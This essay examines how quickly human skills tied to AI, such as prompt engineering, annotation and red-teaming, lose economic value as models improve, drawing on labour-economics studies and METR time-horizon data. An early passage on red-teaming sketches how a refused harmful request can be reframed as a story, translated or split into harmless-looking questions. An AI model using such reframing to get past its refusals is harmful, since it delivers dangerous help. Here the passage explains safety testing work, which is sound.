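# How fast AI-specific human skills become obsolete as models improve

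## What are AI-specific skills, and what does it mean for one to become obsolete?

An AI-specific skill is one used to get results from AI systems, train them or test them. The best-known examples are prompt engineering, annotation and red-teaming. Much of this work now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies pay for it because models sometimes misread a request, give a worse answer than they could, or help with something they should refuse. As models improve, companies may stop paying for a skill that makes up for one of these shortcomings, even though the person who has it is as good at it as before.

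Prompt engineering means improving a language model's performance by changing its written instructions, or prompt, rather than the model itself. Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort letters into complaints, claims and questions. The prompt engineer writes an instruction, tests it on two hundred letters that staff have already sorted, and finds that the model files angry questions as complaints. She adds a definition of a complaint and two worked examples, then tests it again. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, describes the same loop of running the model on a set of data, evaluating the results and changing the prompt.

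In annotation, people label, rank, write or grade data that developers use to train or test AI. A typical task is to read a question and two answers from a model and mark the better answer. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a five-point scale for this, running from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some annotators work from a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer.

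Red-teaming is probing an AI system for harmful or unintended behaviour so that its developers can fix it. A red-teamer testing a chatbot before release might ask how to make a poison and get a refusal. She might then put the request in a short story, translate it into another language, or split it into five harmless-looking questions, and record which versions work. Unlike an annotator, who judges the answers she is given, a red-teamer has to come up with questions that produce bad answers.

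### Where the work came from

A language model computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers train it on huge quantities of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that its predictions better match that text. This makes it good at continuing text, which is different from answering a person. Lambert shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model that has had only this first training, supplies George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

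With a raw model, then, the user's wording has to do a good deal of the work, and that gave prompt engineers their opening. The further training gave annotators theirs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its raw model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors, whom the team chose by a screening test. The contractors had to write many of the first prompts themselves, because customers of raw GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The training then went in three steps:

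- The contractors wrote good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
- For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2), each with a winner and a loser. From such pairs the team trained a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score, with higher scores for the answers that people preferred.
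- InstructGPT answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training procedure pushed InstructGPT towards answers that scored well. This step needed no human labels.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on human judgement, and the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time. According to Lambert, developers still use both imitation and human preferences, and have added a stage that rewards answers whose correctness a program can check, as with many problems in mathematics. Red-teaming comes last. Ratings can correct only the behaviour that raters saw, so a developer about to release a model has reason to pay someone to look for bad behaviour that the raters missed.

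### Skill, task and job title

A skill is a person's ability to do something. A task is a unit of work that produces something, such as one ranked pair of answers, and a job title is an employer's name for a bundle of tasks. Any one of these can disappear while the others remain, though people often talk as if they appear and disappear together.

The job title "accounting clerk" still exists, although computers took over much of the recording of transactions and reconciling of bank statements that used to fill clerks' days. Autor and Thompson (2025) point out in *Expertise* that the remaining work was largely problem-solving that needs specialised knowledge. A title can also disappear while its tasks continue, as when a firm stops advertising for prompt engineers but its programmers write prompts every day. And the task of grading answers can grow while a model does the grading, which leaves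 human graders with a skill they have no use for.

Counts of job advertisements mostly track job titles, studies of automation track tasks, and controlled experiments can measure how much a skill improves results. A collapse in one of these measures is weak evidence about the other two.

### What a person adds

Economists call something a complement to AI if it becomes more valuable as AI improves or is used more, and a substitute if it becomes less valuable. The same improvement can substitute for one skill and complement another. A model that handles sloppy requests well makes careful wording less valuable, but if it also produces hundreds of long legal memos, it may make the ability to spot the bad ones more valuable.

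One direct way to see which is happening is to measure human added value, which is the performance of a person and a model together minus that of the model alone. In an invented example, a person and a model each classify 100 contracts, first with an older model and then with a newer one.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Gain over person alone | Human added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
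| Older model | 60 | 70 | 82 | 22 | 12 |
| Newer model | 60 | 88 | 90 | 30 | 2 |

The person has not got worse, and the pair does better than ever, now beating the person working alone by 30 contracts instead of 22. But she contributes only 2 correct answers, down from 12, and an employer who already has the model will notice that drop.

If the newer model was released a year after the older one, we can also use the figures to calculate a half-life, the time it takes for a skill's measured value to fall by half. Assuming steady proportional decline, the half-life is 12 months × ln 2 / ln(12/2), or a little under five months. This assumption is rough because the value probably drops in steps as new models are released.

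Researchers more often report measures other than human added value. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of experiments, distinguishes human augmentation, where the pair beats the person alone, from human-AI synergy, where the pair beats both the person and the AI working alone. When the person is the stronger partner, synergy is a stricter test than human added value. If the person scores 60, the model 40 and the pair 65, human added value is 25 (the pair's score minus the model's), but the pair beats the person by only 5.

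Studies report augmentation much more often than human added value. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 comparisons between people with and without generative AI, but only 171 included a result for the AI alone. The other comparisons can't be used to calculate human added value. A model does nothing without a prompt, so the sensible baseline for measuring prompting skill is the model given the plain request an untrained user would type.

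### Lost value and lost ability

Economists had terms for skills obsolescence long before language models existed. *The economics of skills obsolescence* (De Grip and Van Loo, 2002) reviewed the causes they had proposed. A worker's skills can wear out or waste away from disuse, or external changes in technology, the organisation of firms and the structure of employment can make them obsolete.

Messioui, de Grip and colleagues (2025), in *Does economic skills obsolescence increase older workers' absenteeism?*, distinguish technical from economic obsolescence. Technical obsolescence is the decay of the skill itself through ageing, illness, injury or long disuse. Economic obsolescence occurs when demand for a worker's skills changes but the skills themselves do not. Walter and Lee (2022), in *How Susceptible are Skills to Obsolescence?*, similarly distinguish internal from external causes.

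Workers report both outdated skills and declining ability. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, asked people aged 30 to 55 in Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands and Finland about the previous two years. *Preventing skill obsolescence* (2012) reports that 16 per cent believed technology or reorganisation had made their skills outdated, and 18 to 20 per cent felt less able than before to handle the knowledge-related side of their jobs. These are self-assessments, and workers may not be able to tell whether their abilities have declined or their jobs have become harder.

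The term "obsolescence" is clearest when kept for the economic case, in which a skill loses market value because technology or demand has changed, even though the person is as able as before. "Deskilling" then means losing the ability itself through lack of practice. Usage varies. A study of Swedish care work, *Upskilling, reskilling and deskilling when using welfare technologies*, applies "deskilling" to the erosion or displacement of skills that people used to value, which covers both cases. The narrower definitions are useful because practice can restore a faded ability but not a skill's lost market value.

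The two conditions can also reinforce each other. When nobody pays for a skill, people stop practicing it and eventually can't use it well. Deskilling can also come first, if someone hands a task over to a model and loses the skill while her employer still depends on it.

### Three endings

An AI-specific skill can come to an end because the model takes it over. InstructGPT supplies an early example. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a strong version of raw GPT-3 to compare it with, so two members of the team held a contest. Each spent an hour looking for the best text to put in front of every request, and the text that earned the highest score from the reward model won. Such a prefix did improve GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of the full-sized InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a prefix 71 per cent of the time. So an hour of skilled prompting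 closed part of the gap, and training closed more than that for every user, with no prompting skill required. (The comparison probably flatters InstructGPT somewhat, since the test requests came from people who were writing for InstructGPT models.)

Annotators' work made the prompt writers' skills obsolete, and models have since begun to take over annotation. Lambert writes that human data was at first the only workable source of good answers and reliable feedback, but that this changed once GPT-4-class models could grade answers consistently and far more cheaply. Developers still buy human preferences, and they also want people to write prompts and set tasks at the edge of what models can do.

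A skill can also stop earning extra pay because everyone learns it. It remains useful, and human added value may not fall at all, but an employer has no reason to pay more for what any applicant can do. Autor and Thompson argue that expertise keeps other people out of an occupation and earns a premium that depends on scarcity. In four decades of American data, they found that wages fell and employment rose in occupations where automation had removed the expert tasks, because less expert workers could now enter. A better model might have a similar effect on prompting by making passable prompts easy to write, so it can be hard to tell from pay alone whether a skill has become common or the model has taken it over.

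A broader job can also absorb the skill. Autor and Thompson mention travel expenses, where most professionals keep their own receipts and file their own claims. No profession of receipt management exists, since only the traveller knows what the money was for. Prompting is somewhat similar, because the insurer's complaints manager knows better than any outside specialist what counts as a complaint. A programmer who builds an agent, meaning a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction, also has to do context engineering. This means choosing everything the model sees while it works, including documents, tools, history and the wording of instructions. Such absorption can remove a job title without making the skill less valuable, and the skill may still raise the pay of people with other titles.

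Job ads for prompt engineers would decline in all of these cases. To tell the cases apart, we need to know how much the skill still improves the model's output and whether anyone still earns more for having it.

Whether a skill is worth learning depends on how fast it becomes obsolete. Someone who takes a six-month course in a skill with a half-life of five months will graduate when the skill is worth less than half what it was when she enrolled. Rapid obsolescence could also weaken human oversight, which is people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. Oversight requires much the same abilities as grading and red-teaming. If the paid work that exercises those abilities disappears quickly, people may lose them while AI systems still need checking.

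## Why does a better model lower the value of the skill that served the last one?

Suppose the insurer's model files 60 of every 100 letters correctly from a plain instruction, and 80 with an expert's help. The insurer then switches to a newer model that files 78 correctly from a plain instruction, and 84 with the same expert's help. The expert now adds 6 correctly filed letters per hundred, down from 20.

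Her added value fell because the model improved by 18 letters on its own but by only 4 with her help. A better model could have raised her added value to 21 if it had scored 78 alone and 99 with help. But she can only prevent mistakes that the model would otherwise make, and there are now fewer of them. The older model made 40 mistakes per hundred letters, and she prevented half. The successor makes 22, so preventing half would have added 11. She prevents only 6, presumably because her kind of help doesn't address the causes of most of the remaining mistakes.

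A better model can lower the value of a worker's skill by fixing the weakness that the skill compensated for, by doing the worker's part of the work, or by making the skill so easy that everyone has it. These often happen together, but they affect pay and employment differently.

### The model closes the gap

The fall from 20 to 6 is the simplest case. The newer model interprets the plain instruction more accurately, so the expert has less to correct. The effect on her pay depends on how much the insurer uses the model and whether she has to repeat her work for every letter.

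Say that each correctly filed letter saves the insurer £1, and that it gave the older model 100 letters a day. Her help was worth £20 a day. Because the successor is better, the insurer also gives it emails and claim forms, 500 items a day in all. Her help is now worth 5 × £6, or £30 a day. The total has risen although the value per use has fallen by 70 per cent. (Use has to grow by a factor of 20/6, or about 3.3, for the total to stay where it was.)

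If she helps by going through the doubtful letters, and this takes her an hour per hundred, the most the insurer can sensibly pay her falls from £20 an hour to £6. The work grows from one hour a day to five, but the £30 is realised only if someone will work for £6 an hour. If she can earn £15 an hour elsewhere, she will leave, and the insurer will make do with 78.

If she helps by writing an instruction, the same instruction serves 100 letters or 500. It was worth £20 a day and is now worth £30, so the insurer might pay her more, without needing more of her time. Employment for people like her grows only if companies find more kinds of work for models, each of which needs its own instruction. Prompt engineering is closer to this kind of work, while the work of grading mostly grows with the number of answers, because a grader has to read every one.

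Growth in use depends partly on price. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas explains this using the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. When workers become more productive and their product gets cheaper, employers hire more of them if the elasticity is above one and fewer if it is below. Cheaper sorting doesn't increase the number of letters an insurer receives, but demand for software or legal drafting may be much more elastic.

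### The model does the expert's part

Now suppose the insurer adds a program in which a second model writes instructions, tests them on letters that staff have already sorted, and keeps the best set. This automates the prompt engineer's process. It raises the successor model's score from 78 to 83 correctly sorted letters per hundred. The engineer can still reach 84, so she adds 1 letter per hundred, which is worth £5 a day at 500 letters a day.

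Good instructions are as useful as before, and an experiment comparing plain with elaborate prompts would still find a gain of 5 or 6 letters. That experiment can show whether better prompts still improve the model's results, but not whether a person has to write them.

Growth in use helps her much less here, because the program can handle the extra letters too. The program also limits her pay, since the insurer has no reason to give her more than the value of that one extra letter plus whatever it saves by not running the program. Some human work survives, because somebody has to sort the first two hundred letters and so decide what counts as a correct answer.

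High pay may attract this kind of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, study jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, a surplus called a rent. In their model, firms automate high-rent tasks first, and workers who lose those tasks also lose the surplus. A prompt engineer's premium may come from her scarce skill rather than from the labour-market distortions in their model, but her employer would still save more by automating her work than a clerk's.

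### Everyone learns the skill

In the third case, a software company builds the expert's methods into a tool as instructions and suggestions, and the insurer's ordinary clerks using it reach 84. The expert's methods still add 6 letters per hundred and £30 a day. But the expert now adds nothing that a clerk with the tool can't, so the insurer stops paying extra for her, and the £30 goes to the insurer or its customers.

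| | Without the expert | With the expert | Expert adds per 100 | Items a day | Expert adds per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Successor, same use | 78 | 84 | 6 | 100 | 6 |
| Successor, five times the use | 78 | 84 | 6 | 500 | 30 |
| Same, and a program writes the prompts | 83 | 84 | 1 | 500 | 5 |
| Same use, and clerks have the skill | 84 | 84 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

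Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that expertise has market value only if it is necessary and scarce. Expertise in working around a model's weakness or writing its prompts becomes less necessary when a newer model fixes the weakness or writes its own prompts. When a tool is easy to use, the skill is still necessary but no longer scarce.

They also have evidence that premiums fade as jobs age. Using American survey data from 2011 to 2023, they compared workers in job titles that the Census Bureau had added to its list since 1970 with similar workers in older titles. People in titles from 2000 to 2018 earned nearly 5 per cent more, those in titles from 1980 to 2000 about 1.6 per cent more, and those in titles from the 1970s slightly less. These figures can't rule out that the older titles never paid well. But the premium shrinks with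 age both for titles linked to technology and for the others, which a gradual spread of expertise would explain.

When a skill spreads, the specialist loses out, but nearly everyone else can benefit. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue in *The Turing Transformation* that when AI automates a task, more people may be able to do related work, and their incomes may rise. The insurer's clerk can now set up a sorting system that she would once have had to ask someone else for.

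### Skills tied to one vintage of technology

Chari and Hopenhayn (1991), in *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology*, modelled an economy in which each technology, or vintage, requires its own skills. In the long run, skilled workers are spread across several vintages, and use of a technology peaks some time after it appears. When technical progress speeds up, workers' skills shift towards newer vintages.

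The delay gives workers time to earn something from what they have learned, and for most technologies it has been long. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, traces 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job advertisements. According to *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a digest from the American economics research organisation NBER, a typical technology's presence in the labour market peaks 35 years after its introduction. The share of jobs associated with it that require a degree falls from 57 per cent at first to 34 per cent after 80 years.

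Knowledge of how one language model behaves becomes obsolete much sooner. The insurer can switch to a new model by changing a setting, and it may have to, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, leaving nothing to use the old skill on.

But much of what a prompt engineer knows carries over to a new model, because the model is not a wholly new technology. She may have found a phrase that stops one model from filing angry questions as complaints. That knowledge fits Chari and Hopenhayn's assumption well, and the next release can make it worthless. She also knows how to test an instruction on letters whose correct category is known, and this works on any model. A half-life measured for the phrase would therefore be a poor guide to how long her testing skill stays useful.

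### Whether automation takes the expert part or the routine part

Most jobs combine hard and easy tasks, so a worker's prospects depend on which ones are automated. Autor and Thompson model this with a scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker with expertise of 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Each occupation includes tasks up to some level, plus a few that anybody could do, and its workers must be able to do every task in it that machines can't. Automation starts at the bottom of the scale and moves up.

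Suppose an occupation's hardest task requires expertise of 0.6. While machines can do tasks only up to 0.4, automation raises the workers' pay by taking over their easier tasks and making them more productive. Nobody with expertise below 0.6 can compete with them. Once machines improve further and reach 0.6, the remaining tasks need no expertise, so the experts lose their premium as newcomers bring the wage down to what anyone can earn.

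Computers affected two kinds of American clerk in opposite ways. Accounting clerks were left with the harder parts of their job, and between 1980 and 2018 their average real pay rose from about $13 to $18 an hour while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Stock and inventory clerks lost the more expert tasks, such as checking goods against specifications, and kept the counting and shelving. Their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall in the number of accounting clerks to a shortage of people who could do the harder job, but acknowledge that more productive clerks may simply have met all the demand.

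The insurer's expert writes the model's instructions and decides, with the complaints department, how to classify letters that could go either way. If writing the instructions was the hard part, a model that takes it over leaves her with work anyone in the office could do. If the writing was a chore and the judgement was hard, she becomes more like the accounting clerk. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) makes a related distinction between implementation and judgement. In its model, tools that extend people's thinking replace skill at implementation but make judgement more valuable only in some cases.

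Autor and Thompson assume that the tasks machines leave behind stay with the people who already do the job, but an employer can also reassign those tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could have the radiologist both talk with other doctors and supervise the AI, or it could hire a separate specialist to supervise. The insurer might similarly leave the disputed letters with its complaints manager. The judgement would then become more valuable without benefiting the prompt engineer.

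### Why the remaining human tasks can gain value

Adding up the tasks a machine can do is misleading when failure in one task spoils the others. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 theory of such work after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. The worker's output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

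Suppose a job has n tasks and the worker has h hours. The quality of each task is a times the hours she spends on it, so with equal shares her output is (ah/n)ⁿ. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, she can spread her hours over the other n − k, and output becomes θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ. When k is smaller than n, output rises if

θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k).

The last factor is less than 1, so the machine can do its tasks worse than she did and still raise output. If a job has two tasks and the machine takes over one of them, the factor is 1/2.

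Suppose the insurer's expert has ten hours to divide between writing instructions and checking results, and each hour adds 0.1 to the quality of a task. Five hours on each gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine writes the instructions at a quality of only 0.4, she can spend all ten hours checking, and output rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the machine improves to 0.9, the same ten hours of checking yield an output of 0.9, more than twice as much. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that a worker's income can rise under partial automation, and that measures which add up the exposed tasks overstate how many workers will lose their jobs.

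This holds only while the machine can't do the checking. If it can also check at 0.9, it produces 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 without her, and her human added value drops from the full 0.9 to 0.09. Gans notes that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may be more productive than ever but her employer has a better alternative to employing her.

The skill's value can also fall suddenly. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, firms may automate several tasks at once, even though the machines improve smoothly. Imas gives a reason why the last task is especially exposed. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks still has to employ someone for the other 19, but automating the only task left can save the whole wage. By the same reasoning, an annotator who only marks the better of two answers is in a weak position from the start.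 An employee who grades answers as one of a dozen duties has a safer job.

A human task can also disappear while people are still better at it. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps and find that the cheapest arrangement may give AI a whole run of neighbouring steps, including some that people do better. The insurer's model might sort a letter, look up the policy and draft a reply. A person could sort 6 more letters per hundred correctly, but if stopping every letter for her to check costs more than £6 per hundred, the insurer will leave the sorting to the model. Data on existing automation fit this account, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it.

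### Does new work replace the old?

Better models also create tasks. When the insurer starts sending model-drafted replies, someone may have to take on the new work of investigating the bad ones. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) describe two opposing effects. Automation displaces workers from tasks, while new tasks in which people have the advantage bring workers back in. The economists call the second effect reinstatement.

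The historical case for optimism comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), which linked eight decades of new job titles to census records and patents and concluded that most Americans now work in specialities that did not exist in 1940. Their later study, which used workers' own descriptions of their jobs, suggests a slower turnover. It found that 18.3 per cent of workers were in jobs introduced since 1970, while the older method, based on the share of new titles, would have given about a third. That is still nearly one worker in five, in jobs that telephone operators and typists would have had trouble predicting.

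In recent decades, new work has kept appearing, but not fast enough to reliably make up for what automation removes. *New Frontiers* also finds that inventions that automate an occupation's tasks slow the appearance of new work in that occupation. Over the last four decades, such inventions have reduced demand for labour more strongly than before, while inventions that complement workers have not become any better at raising it. Acemoglu and Restrepo similarly find faster displacement and weaker reinstatement over the three decades before their study.

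How long the new tasks last matters even more. The number of new tasks people are doing at any time is roughly the number that appear each year multiplied by the years each one lasts before a machine takes it over. If 10 appear each year and last 20 years, people have 200 of them. If they last only 2 years, people have 20, and 100 new tasks would have to appear each year to get back to 200.

History offers little guidance on tasks that last only two years. The Census Bureau lists a new job title only once enough workers report it, so a task that lasted only a few years may leave no trace, and these studies largely cover jobs that survived. The version of the list that Autor and colleagues used for recent workers ends in 2018, so it misses the jobs that developed around chatbots. Even the abrupt displacements they mention were slow by the standards of AI. When American cities switched to mechanical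 telephone exchanges between 1920 and 1940, the number of local operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent within a decade.

The progress that creates new AI-specific tasks also makes them obsolete sooner. Suppose developers release models twice as often, and twice as many new tasks appear each year but each lasts half as long. The number of tasks available at any time stays the same, and in that sense the argument from new work holds. But workers have to retrain twice as often. If a task takes six months to learn and lasts two years, learning takes up a quarter of that time. If it lasts one year, learning takes up half, and if it lasts six months, nobody can earn anything from learning it. The work would then go to people who hardly need to train for it because they already know the subject the model is working on, as the insurer's complaints manager does.

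## How fast do skills normally lose value, and how fast are models improving?

Engineers and programmers were replacing outdated skills long before chatbots existed. How quickly their pay advantage shrinks gives a normal speed of obsolescence to compare with that of AI-specific skills. The pace of model improvement is a second basis for comparison, but it is measured in different units and is a poorer guide to pay than it looks.

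### The half-life formula

The half-life calculation for the contracts example works for any skill that loses the same proportion of its value every year. If the value falls from V₀ to V in t years, then

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(V₀/V)

and

yearly loss = 1 − 2^(−1/half-life), with the half-life in years.

A pay premium that drops from 40 to 20 per cent in ten years has a half-life of ten years and loses 1 − 2^(−1/10), or about 6.7 per cent, of its value each year. The yearly loss is more than 5 per cent, the result of dividing 50 per cent by ten, because a premium that shrinks by 5 per cent a year still has 60 per cent of its value after ten years. The yearly loss is about 13 per cent with a half-life of five years and 81 per cent with a half-life of five months.

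### What happens to engineers and programmers

Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, studied skill obsolescence in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) using 22.7 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as obsolete if at least 1,000 advertisements mentioned it in 2007 and it had vanished, or become at most a fifth as frequent, by 2019. About 16 per cent of the computer and mathematical jobs advertised in 2007 asked for a skill, such as Adobe Flash, that was obsolete by 2019. In 2019, 47 per cent of such jobs asked for at least one skill that had been absent or very rare in 2007.

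For each occupation, the economists added up the rises and falls in each skill's share of the advertisements, counting both as positive. If one skill drops from 30 to 10 per cent of an occupation's advertisements and another rises from nothing to 25 per cent, they add 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 to the total. The total was 4.8 for computer occupations and 1.6 for school teachers. The economists then calculated a rate of skill change for each degree subject from the jobs that graduates held at ages 23 to 26, and compared it with the earnings of graduates aged 23 to 50 in a large census survey.

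Graduates in fast-changing subjects started with a big pay advantage, which shrank with age. Applying the formula to the published premiums, and counting 26 years from age 24 to age 50, gives these half-lives:

| Group with the premium | Early premium | Later premium | Years | Half-life | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering graduates | 45% | 33% | 26 | 58 years | 1.2% |
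| Business graduates | 38% | 20% | 26 | 28 years | 2.4% |
| Graduates in faster-changing subjects, leaving out education degrees | 52% | 16% | 26 | 15 years | 4.4% |
| Graduates in other subjects who work in computing or engineering | 40% | 20% | 10 | 10 years | 6.7% |

The working-paper version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work*, reports that the return to applied STEM degrees falls by more than 50 per cent in the first decade of working life. The published article reports a much smaller decline for computer science and engineering graduates. Those graduates' advantage even grew with age if they worked outside computing and engineering, so the decline seems to come from the fast-changing jobs, not the degree.

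A shrinking premium doesn't mean shrinking pay. In Deming and Noray's model, a worker's pay in year t of her career is

w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1),

where w is the career's basic wage, H is what she learned in education, a is what she learns each year on the job, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Learning raises her pay and obsolescence lowers it.

The half-life of a pay premium can be much shorter than the half-life of the skill behind it. In a hypothetical example, two graduates start with equal skill, and each would double it in ten years if nothing became obsolete. He starts on £20,000 in a career where 2 per cent of the tasks change each year, and she starts on £28,000 in one where 3.5 per cent do. Ten years later he earns about £32,700 and she earns about £39,200. Her premium over him has halved, from 40 to 20 per cent, but obsolescence has taken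 only 30 per cent off the value of her skill (0.965¹⁰ is 0.70), and her pay has risen by £11,200.

Some of the decline may also come from the ablest workers leaving STEM. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher on an aptitude test were 5 percentage points more likely to be in a STEM job at 24, but no more likely by 40. If the ablest leave, average pay among those who remain will fall behind even when nobody's skills have lost value. In the model, though, they leave because of obsolescence, since fast learners gain most in careers where skills last.

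### Do skills have a half-life of five years?

Articles about training often give skills a half-life of a few years, frequently without a source. They seldom make clear whether this refers to the pay a skill earns, the number of employers who ask for it, or the share of what people learned that is still in use.

The job advertisements allow a rough test of whether demand for a typical computing skill halves every five years. If it did, demand would fall to 2^(−12/5), or 19 per cent, of its original level after twelve years, just low enough for Deming and Noray to count the skill as obsolete. Most computing advertisements from 2007 would then have listed an obsolete skill, but only 16 per cent did. The pay figures don't support a five-year half-life either, since the shortest in the table is ten years.

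This test could miss some obsolescence, because a skill can keep its name while its content changes. A programmer who learned Python in 2007 and never updated her knowledge would have struggled in a Python job in 2019. One rough measure of how fast knowledge itself loses value is how quickly researchers stop citing older work. McDowell (1982), whom Deming and Noray cite, found faster decay in physics and chemistry than in history and English, so a single figure for all skills makes little sense.

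Skills tied to one product can lose value much faster than average. Horton and Tambe (2019) studied what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash. Demand for Flash skills quickly disappeared, but the programmers' wages didn't suffer because they soon learned other technical skills. Their pay therefore didn't show that their Flash skills had become obsolete. Prompt engineers who know the quirks of one model may be in a similar position, if they have other skills to move to.

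### How fast models improve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

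GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

METR first estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a revision in early 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from coverage in The Information, that the doubling time is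 now about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model. In a note for METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors gave Claude Opus 4.5's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

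Some doublings of task length add much more difficulty than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Difficulty climbs steadily above 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

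A bigger problem for anyone interested in jobs is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people whose times set the scale start without background knowledge, like new hires. The horizon also varies by field. In the METR note, horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen was about two minutes.

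In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from other benchmark scores, so the exact ratios deserve some caution, but that conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

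### Is progress itself speeding up?

A skill might lose value faster in 2027 than it did in 2025 if models are improving at an increasing rate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees over eleven weeks and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment.

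The main public evidence on how fast models are improving is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

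METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

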